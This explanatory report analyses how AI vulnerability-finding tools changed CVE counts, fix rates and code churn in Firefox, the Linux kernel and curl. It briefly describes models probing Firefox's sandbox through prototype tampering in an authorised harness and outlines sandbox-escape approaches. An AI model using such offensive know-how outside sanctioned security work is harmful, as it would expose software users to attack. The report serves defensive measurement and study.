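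Another LWN reader pointed out that 271 real flaws would be less impressive if Mozilla had picked them out of 27,100 claims. Mozilla did not say how many reports it rejected, but a ratio near 100 claims per real flaw seems unlikely because the harness tested suspected flaws before reporting them.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to any flaw that ordinary browsing could trigger and that has certain symptoms, such as a memory checker reporting that the browser used memory it had already released. A flaw can be rated high even if nobody has built an exploit for it.

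Several of the dozen bug reports that Mozilla made public describe sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, called a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that process still needs a second flaw to get out. The model could search for such flaws by rewriting the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker already controlled it. Another report describes a bug that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a web page's table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit number in the layout code.

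Mozilla's engineers also saw many failed attempts in the harness's logs. The models kept trying to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, but Mozilla had already frozen these after human researchers used the same method. The same model will therefore find fewer flaws in a program whose developers have blocked a whole class of attack, even if the model searches just as well.

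### How 316 bugs became three CVE records

The CVE List covers the 271 flaws in three records because Mozilla bundles the bugs it finds internally. For Firefox 150, it put 154 bugs into CVE-2026-6784, 55 into CVE-2026-6785 and 107 into CVE-2026-6786. The total is 316 because the records also include bugs that Mozilla found by other means.

This is looser than the CVE Program's rule on independently fixable flaws, which Mozilla follows for outside reports. Anthropic's researchers had reported three flaws earlier, and each got its own record in the same period. These three flaws therefore added as much to the public count as 316 found internally. Some other browser makers assign no identifiers to flaws they find themselves.

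Gamblin counted 176 Mozilla records for January to April. If Mozilla had given each of the 316 bugs its own record, the count would have been 489. Epoch AI's graph of 21 organisations includes Mozilla, but the best-documented set of Mythos Preview discoveries added at most three records to the graph.

### The Linux kernel

Linux developers, by contrast, assign a CVE identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because the kernel controls the whole machine and it is often unclear which of its bugs an attacker could use. They normally do this once the fix has reached a stable release, without requiring anyone to demonstrate an attack. If they bundled bugs as heavily as Mozilla did in Firefox 150, 2,000 records would become about 19.

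Greg Kroah-Hartman, cited earlier as Greg KH, published a chart of CVE records for each kernel release. The count stayed around 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts it at roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. TechSpot (2026) read the same chart as showing about 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. On either reading, the count at least doubled with 7.0 and then kept growing.

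Because the rule is broad, the count is a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws are. According to TechSpot, the vast majority of them have low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that hardly anyone uses. But the developers had applied the rule for eleven releases with little change in the number of flaws recorded, so a looser definition is unlikely to explain the sudden rise.

TechSpot attributes most of the recent discoveries to AI code review and language models, but gives no breakdown like Mozilla's. Several models were involved, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which recently helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including the kernel. Kroah-Hartman has said that AI-written reports abruptly became good in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so at least the start of the rise must have had another cause.

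Reports to the kernel's private security list rose at least elevenfold in two years, from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. CVE records per release rose only three- or fourfold. Many reports may be duplicates, and many records come from routine fixes that never passed through the list. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

Maintainers have responded partly by deleting code. Earlier in the year they removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. Together these had contained dozens of recorded flaws. Deleting code also removes its undiscovered flaws, which leaves fewer to find.

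### curl

curl is tiny by comparison, with about 176,000 lines of C code against the kernel's 40 million. It has also had many audits. In 2016 five experts from the security firm Cure53 spent 20 days on it and reported 23 issues, nine of them security flaws, according to Security Affairs. Since then the project has added years of fuzzing, several more audits and constant use of conventional code scanners.

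Stenberg was at first one of the best-known critics of AI bug reports. In his 2025 post "Death by a thousand slops", he complained about reports that looked plausible but wasted the team's time. curl received so many of these reports that it closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

Within weeks the reports had changed. In *Approaching zero bugs?* and other posts from April, Stenberg (2026) described reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of them proving to be real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of bad AI reports. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) complained that by late May the team was getting more than one report a day. By autumn every report involved AI to some extent, and people who dislike AI kept telling him to "ignore the slop". He answered in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts that the reports were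 mostly accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave users exposed.

The project publishes most of its CVE records together with a new release. These are the figures up to Stenberg (2026), in *curl 8.23.0*:

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since last release | Security fixes | Fixes per week | Total since curl began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 49 | 8 | 1.1 | 188 |
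| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 56 | 18 | 2.3 | 206 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 70 | 9 | 0.9 | 215 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 42 | 24 | 4.0 | 239 |

The curl maintainers were exhausted and accepted no vulnerability reports in July. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and the posts around it called this pause the "summer of bliss". Because of the pause, the first three rows alone could give the false impression that curl was running out of flaws by September. Stenberg also belonged to the security teams of other projects, where reports did not really slow down.

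Future counts may fall for a similar reason. The team has begun to demand more before it accepts a report as a Low-severity vulnerability, because AI models keep finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use. The team can't stop assigning numbers to Low-severity flaws, because another issuer could then assign them instead.

Stenberg has proposed the age of newly found flaws as a test of whether a project is approaching zero bugs. If tools were finding nearly everything, the only flaws left to find would be recent mistakes, and the average age at discovery would drop towards zero. In April, neither the average age nor the rate of bug fixes had begun to fall. A month earlier, curl had announced its oldest flaw up to that point, which had gone unnoticed for almost 25 years. The June release fixed a slightly older one. The test can't measure progress very well until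 a project is close to zero bugs, though, because the average age may stay high while tools are working through old code.

### The scans by Mythos Preview and AISLE

Anthropic offered the curl project access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. The access never arrived, so Stenberg let someone who had it scan curl and send him the report. By then AISLE, ZeroPath (another AI scanner) and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, perhaps a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities with CVE records. Stenberg had written in his *Daniel's week* email of 13 March 2026 that these three tools seemed to have reported most of what they could find.

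The report of 6 May claimed five vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, a Low-severity flaw. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", though he said it might be a little better than earlier tools and might do much better on other code.

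His post drew many more people to curl. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for one release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) counts four as medium severity and 14 as low. AISLE found six of them. According to AISLE, the next-best AI security company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's models and those using OpenAI's found one each.

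On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then scanned curl's code and, in late August, found a different set of six vulnerabilities. It sent 29 reports in total. Apart from the six vulnerabilities, AISLE counts one report as a false alarm and describes the rest as valid minor bugs.

| Search of curl | Reported | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
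|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 issues | 1 | Not stated |
| Mythos and Codex Security, August | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AISLE, late August | 29 reports | 6 | 22 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 |

The June row comes from Stenberg's email of 12 June about a week an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. OSS Scanner is Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects on its own machines.

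The precision of the November scan depends heavily on what counts as correct, so a developer and a maintainer could publish very different figures for it. Stenberg found a real problem of some kind in 41 of the 45 reports (91%), but a vulnerability in only 11%. He judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. One of the four wrong reports had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described.

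### Were the scans comparable?

AISLE presents both sets of six as evidence that its system can beat a frontier model. The order of events partly supports this. AISLE reported its first six after the Mythos Preview scan. One of them, an authentication flaw, had been in curl since March 2001, so the scan must have missed it.

The scan report also listed HTTP/2 (a protocol for loading web pages) and every authentication method among the areas covered. It stated that there were no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Three of AISLE's six flaws were memory errors, including one in HTTP/2 and one in authentication. Unless these errors entered the code after the scan, Mythos Preview missed them too.

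But AISLE had a long head start. It began scanning curl in 2025, and its early work produced 29 valid findings and five CVE records. The curl project has used AISLE's system since February 2026. AISLE's engineers had months to learn which reports the curl team would accept and to adjust their system, while Mythos Preview was run on curl once, by someone outside the project. AISLE's earlier scans had also missed the flaw from 2001. AISLE claims it can outperform frontier models at a fraction of the cost, but its announcement gives no cost for either search.

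The August comparison is cleaner. Stenberg posted Mythos's empty results before AISLE had any, so nobody could have chosen the baseline afterwards, and his team decided which reports were real. Fort summed it up as "six to zero". Kroah-Hartman replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing in Linux. But the zero covers only the flaws that remained after the curl team had dealt with Mythos's earlier findings. The comparison shows that AISLE could find flaws that Mythos, as curl was then using it, did not. It doesn't measure how many flaws each system would have found in untouched code.

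Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, the first flaw in almost three years that curl rated High. If a malicious server cancelled an upload at the right moment, curl kept a pointer to memory it had already released. The server could fill that memory with its own data and, under rare conditions, make curl run its chosen code. AISLE's 29 reports had not led to a fix for this flaw, which was more serious than any of AISLE's six. Either somebody had only just introduced it, or AISLE, Mythos and Codex Security had all missed it in August.

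AISLE has still found more vulnerabilities in curl than anyone else, with 35 CVE records by the time the project published its audit report in October. That total took more than a year of work by AISLE's engineers as well as its software.

### Why did Mythos Preview find so little in curl?

A small program offers an attacker fewer ways in, and curl, a data transfer tool, has far fewer features than Firefox. Curl lacked severe flaws, but it had many flaws overall. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than 400 per million lines of code. The nearly 2,000 records for Linux 7.2 come to about 50 per million. The two projects count differently, and curl may have been searched more per line, but it clearly still had many flaws left to find in May.

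Epoch AI offered another explanation in June: earlier AI systems had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Stenberg also thought that the first tools had found the easier bugs. This probably explains part of the result, but the three releases after the scan fixed 51 vulnerabilities, and the scan had found only one of them. If 50 of the 51 were already in the code in May, the scan found 2% of those.

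The Firefox result makes it hard to believe that the model was simply weak. Mozilla used a pipeline that its engineers had tuned for weeks, ran it many times in parallel and could test each suspected flaw automatically. The curl scan was a single review in which the model read the source code and rechecked its own findings. Stenberg guessed from the low number of false alarms that the scan had also used a high threshold for certainty, which would have removed some real flaws too.

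The most likely explanation is therefore that the search was cautious and fairly small, and covered code that other AI tools had already checked. OSS Scanner's later success fits this explanation, since it suggests that Anthropic's technology could find more in curl with a different setup. That success isn't proof, because Stenberg did not know which model OSS Scanner used, and the model may have been a newer one.

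### What the three cases have in common

In all three projects, the change began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Firefox's monthly fixes had more than doubled by February, good AI reports reached the kernel in early 2026, and curl's reports improved in March. Some of this may have involved Mythos Preview, which a few partners had early. But Mozilla was using Opus 4.6, and curl's reports came from outsiders using many different tools, so the shift from useless to useful AI reports doesn't seem to have depended on one model. Only Firefox had a further jump that its maintainers can trace to Mythos Preview.

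The sizes of the increases are much harder to compare. If a model found 100 real bugs with some security relevance in each project, and the developers fixed them all, Mozilla might publish one CVE record if its own staff ran the model. The kernel developers might publish close to 100, and the curl team might publish between 10 and 25, based on how it judged the AISLE and OSS Scanner reports. Severity ratings differ just as much. Mozilla rates many memory errors high based on their symptoms, while curl's team rated a double free (releasing the same memory twice) as medium and most of its other flaws as low.

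A fair test of two systems would give both the same budget and the same version of the code, ideally one neither had searched before. To compare models, the tester would also put both in the same harness. To compare products such as AISLE's, the tester could let each company use its own harness, but would have to limit or at least record the help from its engineers. Maintainers would then judge all the reports by the same rule, without knowing which system sent each one. One program might happen to suit one system, so the tester would need to repeat the test on several programs.

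If both systems searched the same version, the overlap between their findings could also be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If one system found 12 flaws and the other found 10, with 4 in common, the second would have found a third of the first one's flaws. If all the flaws were equally easy to find, the second system's 10 would presumably be a third of all the flaws in the program, or about 30 in total. The curl scans can't provide such an estimate, because the team kept fixing one tool's findings before the next tool searched.

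## Code churn and security fixes

Mozilla published only three CVE records for 316 Firefox bugs, but its engineers still had to change the code to fix them. Measuring code changes might therefore reveal AI discoveries that CVE counts miss, at least in open-source software.

### How to calculate churn

Programmers keep code in a version control system such as Git, which stores each change as a commit, along with its author, date and a message describing it. Git can also compare two versions of a file and list the lines that differ. It treats a rewritten line as a deletion plus an addition. If a programmer repairs the image library from the first example by rewriting one line and adding two that check the title's length, Git lists three added lines and one deleted line.

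Absolute churn is the number of changed lines, and relative churn is that number divided by the size of the code base. Both depend partly on how changes are counted. If a programmer rewrites the same line on three days in a month, a researcher who adds up the commits will count it three times, while one who compares the code at the start and end of the month will count it once. Reformatting a file can also change thousands of lines without changing what the program does.

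The table shows two months in the life of an invented program.

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | 1,000,000 lines | 1,000,000 lines |
| Lines changed | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Lines changed in security fixes | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Relative churn | 4% | 9% |
| Security fixes as a share of churn | 3.75% | 6.7% |

The rise in relative churn is poor evidence of AI discovery, because 45,500 of the 50,000 additional lines are unrelated to security fixes. The developers may have used an AI coding tool to write features faster.

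The number of lines changed in security fixes looks more promising because it quadrupled, but the increase could come from more fixes or longer ones. If the average fix changed 15 lines in both months, the developers went from 100 fixes to 400, and a better model may have found the additional flaws. If the average fix grew from 15 lines to 60, they made 100 fixes in both months. Security fixes' share of total churn can also mislead, because if feature work had raised the total to 200,000 lines, the share would have fallen to 3% even though the lines in security fixes quadrupled.

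Counting fixes instead of changed lines keeps patch size from distorting the measure. One flaw may still need several patches, a problem that *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines in open-source software, and a careless count would include that flaw more than once. Deleting code can also produce a lot of churn and remove flaws without anyone discovering them, as probably happened when the Linux kernel's developers deleted the old ISDN code.

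### Churn as a warning of future flaws

Software engineers have mostly used churn to predict where bugs will turn up. Nagappan and Ball (2005) tried to explain why some Windows Server 2003 binaries, or compiled program files, had more defects per thousand lines than others in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*. They compared the original release with its first service pack, a large bundle of updates. The software had about 45 million lines of code in 2,465 binaries.

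Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, explained only 5% of the variation in defect density, while a set of eight relative measures explained 81%. The relative measures included changed lines divided by total lines, the share of files that had changed, and how often each of those files had changed. Nagappan and Ball then fitted a model to two thirds of the binaries and used it to rank the rest by defect density. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.93.

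Part of this advantage may be arithmetic, because defects per line and changed lines per line are both divided by the size of the binary. Both therefore tend to be high in a small binary, even if changes don't cause defects. The result also comes from a single, very large Microsoft product.

One of the eight measures could help with the invented program. Nagappan and Ball divided added and changed lines by deleted lines, reasoning that new features add far more code than they remove. If this ratio rose sharply between the two months, new features would be a more likely explanation than repairs.

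*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) examined whether churn could also predict vulnerabilities in Firefox and the version of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. In both, vulnerable files had changed more than other files. For Firefox, models that used churn or developer activity data identified 68% to 88% of the vulnerable files, depending on the release.

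However, fewer than 5% of the files that the models flagged had a known vulnerability, mainly because less than 1.4% of all files were vulnerable. Suppose 140 of 10,000 files are vulnerable, and a model catches 80% of them but also flags 25% of the others. It will flag 112 vulnerable files and 2,465 others, a precision of about 4%. Shin and colleagues considered it dangerous to rely on a single metric.

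Later work found that bursts of changes predict defects better than churn does. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, by Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues, reported that defects in Windows Vista were concentrated in components that developers had changed repeatedly within a short time. An AI scan followed by weeks of urgent patching would also produce a burst, so a burst could mean that developers are removing flaws or adding them.

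Code churn can come from fixing flaws, but it also causes new ones. If developers use AI to write more code, they will probably introduce more flaws, and a model that scans the code will have more to find. Churn and security fixes could therefore both rise for years even if the model's ability to find flaws stayed the same.

No published study appears to have validated churn as a measure of an AI model's cyber capability. Researchers could test it by having several models of known ability search the same code on the same budget, then checking whether the better models led to more churn. Without such a test, a rise in churn is a reason to investigate a project but is very weak evidence of the model's capability.

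### Security fixes without a CVE record

Anyone who wants to count security fixes first has to pick them out from ordinary changes. Bommarito (2026), in *The Scrutiny Gradient*, did this for 1,139,828 commits from 22 projects that form the base of a Linux system, including the kernel, curl and OpenSSL. Bommarito flagged a commit if it met any of five conditions:

- Its message contained a security term, such as "use-after-free" or "buffer overflow".
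- It named an earlier commit whose mistake it corrected.
- It carried a marker for copying the change into older, stable kernel versions.
- It credited syzbot, an automated system that fuzzes the kernel.
- It changed a file in one of the kernel's security or cryptography folders.

This produced 23,122 commits, 2% of the total. Of these, 1,296 (5.6%) mentioned a CVE identifier, and Bommarito concluded that CVE-based measurement captures roughly one in twenty security fixes.

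Reviewers checked a sample of 30 commits flagged as security fixes and judged 14 of them (46.7%) to be correctly flagged. If the same rate applies to the 21,826 flagged commits that mention no CVE, about 10,000 of them are real security fixes. Because the sample was so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6,600 to 13,900.

The 5.6% also undercounts fixes that have a CVE record, because kernel developers normally assign the identifier too late to mention it in the original commit message. Only 352 kernel commits in the data mention a CVE, yet the kernel's developers had published 6,239 CVE records since February 2024. Under the stated rule, all 27,733 kernel commits that Bommarito reports as having a stable-version marker should have been flagged, but the total for flagged kernel commits is only 20,057.

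One of Bommarito's examples shows the timing problem. On 6 April 2026, developers fixed a kernel function that could leak three bytes of leftover memory to other programs. The commit had no CVE identifier when Bommarito froze the data 16 days later, but it may have received one since.

Commits provide information that CVE records do not, and they usually appear earlier. Of the 1,051 vulnerabilities for which Bommarito had both fix and disclosure dates, 77.6% had a fix in the public code on or before the day of disclosure, and 43% had one at least 30 days earlier. A researcher who watches commits could therefore notice a wave of discoveries before it reaches the CVE List.

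Commit counts can also show when a rise in CVE records comes from a change in labelling. Bommarito found roughly 2,000 flagged commits a year in the kernel from 2019, with little change in February 2024, when kernel developers began issuing CVE records by the thousand. Someone who counted only CVE records might have concluded that the kernel had suddenly become much less secure, or that people had become much better at finding its flaws. The data end two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so they can serve as a baseline for the growth in 2026 but can't explain it.

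### How old the bugs are

Commits can also show how long a bug went unnoticed. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line starting with "Fixes:" that names the commit that introduced it. In *Who Writes the Bugs?*, Qu used these lines to trace about 125,000 kernel bugs to their origins. The bugs had survived 2.1 years on average.

Qu calls these bugs vulnerabilities, but developers use the same line for ordinary bugs. Qu's software could not determine the type of about 68,000 of the bugs it 	examined. The data probably also include security fixes that developers deliberately described as routine, which Qu had no way to identify.

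A bug can survive for years because it is hard to find. Race conditions, which occur only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.0 years on average. A bug can also survive because few people are looking for it. Bugs in Intel's graphics driver, which has good fuzzing tools and active reviewers, lasted about 1.4 years, while those in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and factories, lasted 4.2 years. Bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when the programmers who introduced them made the fix, and 2.59 years when somebody else did.

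The age of flaws also varies between projects. For flaws with a CVE record, Bommarito found a median age of 3.7 years in the kernel, 1.9 years in systemd (which starts and manages a Linux system's services) and 12.3 years in CPython, the standard version of Python. If an AI company scanned systemd one month and CPython the next, the average age of the flaws it found might rise sharply even if the model hadn't changed.

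The 6- to 11-fold rise in reports of old, severe flaws therefore needs careful interpretation. Among all the flaws that Lbath and colleagues could date, the share at least ten years old rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

Suppose issuers publish 100 datable flaws a month, 10 of them old. The total then rises to 400 and the old share to 18%, which makes 72 old flaws, or 7.2 times as many. If the share had stayed at 10%, there would have been 40, so the growth in reports alone explains a fourfold increase. The rise in the share is better evidence than the rise in the count that people can now find flaws earlier searchers missed, although they may also have started to pay more attention to old code.

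### How fast and how often developers fix flaws

Developers have hardly become faster at repairing software so far, though we might expect them to if AI models could both find flaws and write good patches. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

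This result supports only limited conclusions. The programme gives vendors 120 days, and many may plan their work around that deadline even if they could write a patch sooner. The median covers only fixed flaws, so a growing backlog of unfixed ones would not affect it at first. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. If vendors receive three times as many reports and still fix them at the same speed, they are doing three times as much repair work.

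Chrome's figures include AI discoveries. Its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They fixed flaws in only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. These reports may come with better evidence or a suggested patch, or they may describe simpler flaws.

The share of reports that developers fix varies much more than the speed of the fixes. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, some of which began before language models could find flaws. The programmes include OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects; Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers; FuzzingBrain, an AI system; and Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs.

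| Programme | How developers receive reports | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | Through their normal workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected individually | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected individually | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected individually | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
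| Anthropic, after outside assessment | In bulk | About 1,900 | 25% |
| Anthropic, without outside assessment | In bulk | About 3,200 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Developers fixed 5% to 26% of the bulk reports, compared with 58% to 94% of the selected ones. Syzbot's reports had the same problem years earlier, so the low shares are not unique to AI. Some bulk reports were wrong, and developers had only had a few months to fix many of the recent ones. On Anthropic's dashboard, for example, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% in May to 12% in November.

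These differences make the number of fixes a poor measure of discovery. If a model found 500 real flaws, developers would fix 470 of them at Big Sleep's rate but only 25 at the rate for Anthropic's unassessed reports. The number also depends on who pays for the repairs. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos. It also cites a November report in which Linus Torvalds saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. A decline might mean that the models are finding fewer flaws, or that maintainers can't keep up.

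### Patches that fail or cause harm

A security fix doesn't always remove the flaw. Li and Paxson examined 4,080 security fixes in 2017, before AI models wrote patches, and found that about 7% left some of the vulnerability in place, according to Lbath and colleagues. A researcher who counts commits would record each incomplete fix as a success and might record the later repair as another.

Evidence on patches written by AI is thin. By OpenAI's own count, developers rolled back 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a service that finds and patches flaws for selected partners. This rate isn't comparable with Li and Paxson's 7%, because developers usually roll back a patch when it has broken something, and a patch that only partly fixes a flaw may break nothing. In Patch the Planet, maintainers merged 69% of the submitted patches. They may have rejected the rest because the patches were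 wrong or because they preferred to write their own.

In November 2026 many people blamed hurried patching for a series of computer failures. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine incidents between 12 and 17 November, at organisations including Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. None involved a cyberattack, according to press reports. Bank executives and the NSA told Congress that work to fix vulnerabilities had caused the outages, and other officials said the same in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

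The published evidence for this is weak. Hochstein found explicit reports of vulnerability patching for only one of the nine incidents, the one at the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, and that the Trump administration then saw no indication that the outages were linked. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in a week, but its research chief considered the cluster "a bit of a coincidence" and saw a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

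Even if patches caused most of these failures, the patches may have been no worse than earlier ones. Organisations were probably installing far more of them than a year before. If one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage, an organisation that installs three times as many patches can expect three times as many such outages.

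## Firms with and without access to a frontier model

Comparing firms with and without access to a particular model can control for changes that affected both groups. Mosk made this comparison for Project Glasswing.

### Comparing changes instead of totals

In the six months before the launch, the average Glasswing firm in Mosk's data disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month. Afterwards it disclosed about 116, four times as many. Chinese firms, which could not use the model, went from a total of 157 a month to 193, an increase of 1.2 times. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms', the average Glasswing firm would have disclosed about 36 a month, and the actual number was 3.2 times that.

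Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In a famous example, described in *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, where the minimum wage rose in April 1992, with employment in Pennsylvania, where it did not.

The two groups can differ at the start, but they must satisfy the parallel trends assumption, which means that they would have changed in the same way if neither had received the treatment. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out that researchers can't test this directly, because they can't observe what the treated group would have done without the treatment. Instead, they check whether the groups moved together beforehand. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds that the treatment must have no effect before its official start. Glasswing violates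 this condition slightly, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. The main estimate counts March as a month without access, so it probably understates the effect a little.

### Thirteen firms against 267

The treated firms are the twelve launch partners, which had access from April 2026, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic chose them, and all are large American organisations whose software many others depend on. The Chinese firms were excluded under a broader policy. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models, wherever they operate.

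Mosk identified 27 Chinese technology firms by name, such as Huawei and Lenovo, and treated each of the other 240 Chinese vendors in the data as its own firm. Each flaw counts towards the firm whose product contains it, so a flaw in Chrome counts towards Google but not Microsoft, even though Chrome runs on Windows. Mosk also added flaws that appear only in China's national database.

The study covers October 2025 to September 2026 and estimates this equation:

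log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*N*ᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities that firm *i* disclosed in month *t*. The firm effect *α*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size. The month effect *δ*ₜ accounts for anything that changed for every firm in the same month. Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ equals 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms'. *ε*ᵢₜ is the variation these terms don't explain.

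Using logarithms compares the groups' proportional growth, which makes sense when one group is so much larger than the other. The formula e^*β* − 1 converts *β* into a percentage. Mosk adds 1 to each count because many firms disclosed nothing in some months and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### How much did disclosures rise?

The main estimate of *β* is 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120% in disclosures. From a starting point of 29, this is about 36 more disclosures per firm per month. The table shows how the estimate changes with the method.

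| Version | *β* | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, against Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Poisson model of the counts | 1.136 | +211% |
| Without Anthropic | 0.862 | +137% |
| Separate trend for Glasswing firms, data from January 2024 | 0.687 | +99% |
| Separate term for Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |

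The Poisson estimate is close to the simple calculation above, in which the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose to 3.2 times the expected number. It is higher than the main estimate because it gives more weight to firms with more vulnerabilities, while the main estimate weights all 13 firms equally. Google's disclosures rose from an average of 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month from June to September, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation's hardly changed, and the bank JPMorganChase had none at any point. The group's total therefore roughly tripled relative to the Chinese firms, although the typical member's disclosures only about doubled.

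As a placebo test, Mosk ran the same analysis as if Glasswing had started a year earlier and found no effect, so comparing these two groups with this method doesn't always produce an increase.

Chinese firms also couldn't use Anthropic's public models, including Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Mosk therefore added a second term that equals 1 for Glasswing firms from February onwards. The estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 63%, and the February term came to 57%. The February term also covers March, when partners already had Mythos Preview, so it can't be credited to Opus 4.6 alone. In the Poisson version, nearly all of the increase came after April.

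### What the firms found, and who found it

Many of the additional flaws were serious. High-impact vulnerabilities, those with above-median scores for potential damage, rose to about two and a half times their expected number, or roughly 23 more per firm per month. Flaws that attackers could exploit remotely without a password about doubled. Memory flaws, which AI models can confirm easily, also roughly doubled, but other types rose at least as much.

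The firms are unlikely to have been releasing a backlog of flaws they already knew about. A backlog would have produced records with unusually old reservation dates, but the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change relative to the Chinese firms. This doesn't prove that the firms had only just found the flaws, because a vendor may reserve a number only once its fix is ready.

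The number of flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Mosk calls this the most direct evidence that the model produced new information. However, the number found by outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54. The rest of the increase came from flaws with no named finder.

Some of those outsiders may have used Mythos Preview, because the category includes AI companies and staff of one Glasswing firm who searched another's products. But people credited without any affiliation also tripled their finds, from 11 to 33 a month per firm. When Mosk ran the main equation for these people alone, the estimate was 0.559, almost the same as the 0.576 for the firms' own teams. The logarithm partly explains the similarity, since the internal counts grew much faster from a very low base. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so something else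 must also have increased discoveries in the Glasswing firms' software. Plausible causes include better public models and more interest in these firms' products.

### Did repairs slow down?

Mosk measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, whose reports don't depend on what a vendor's own staff find. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software.

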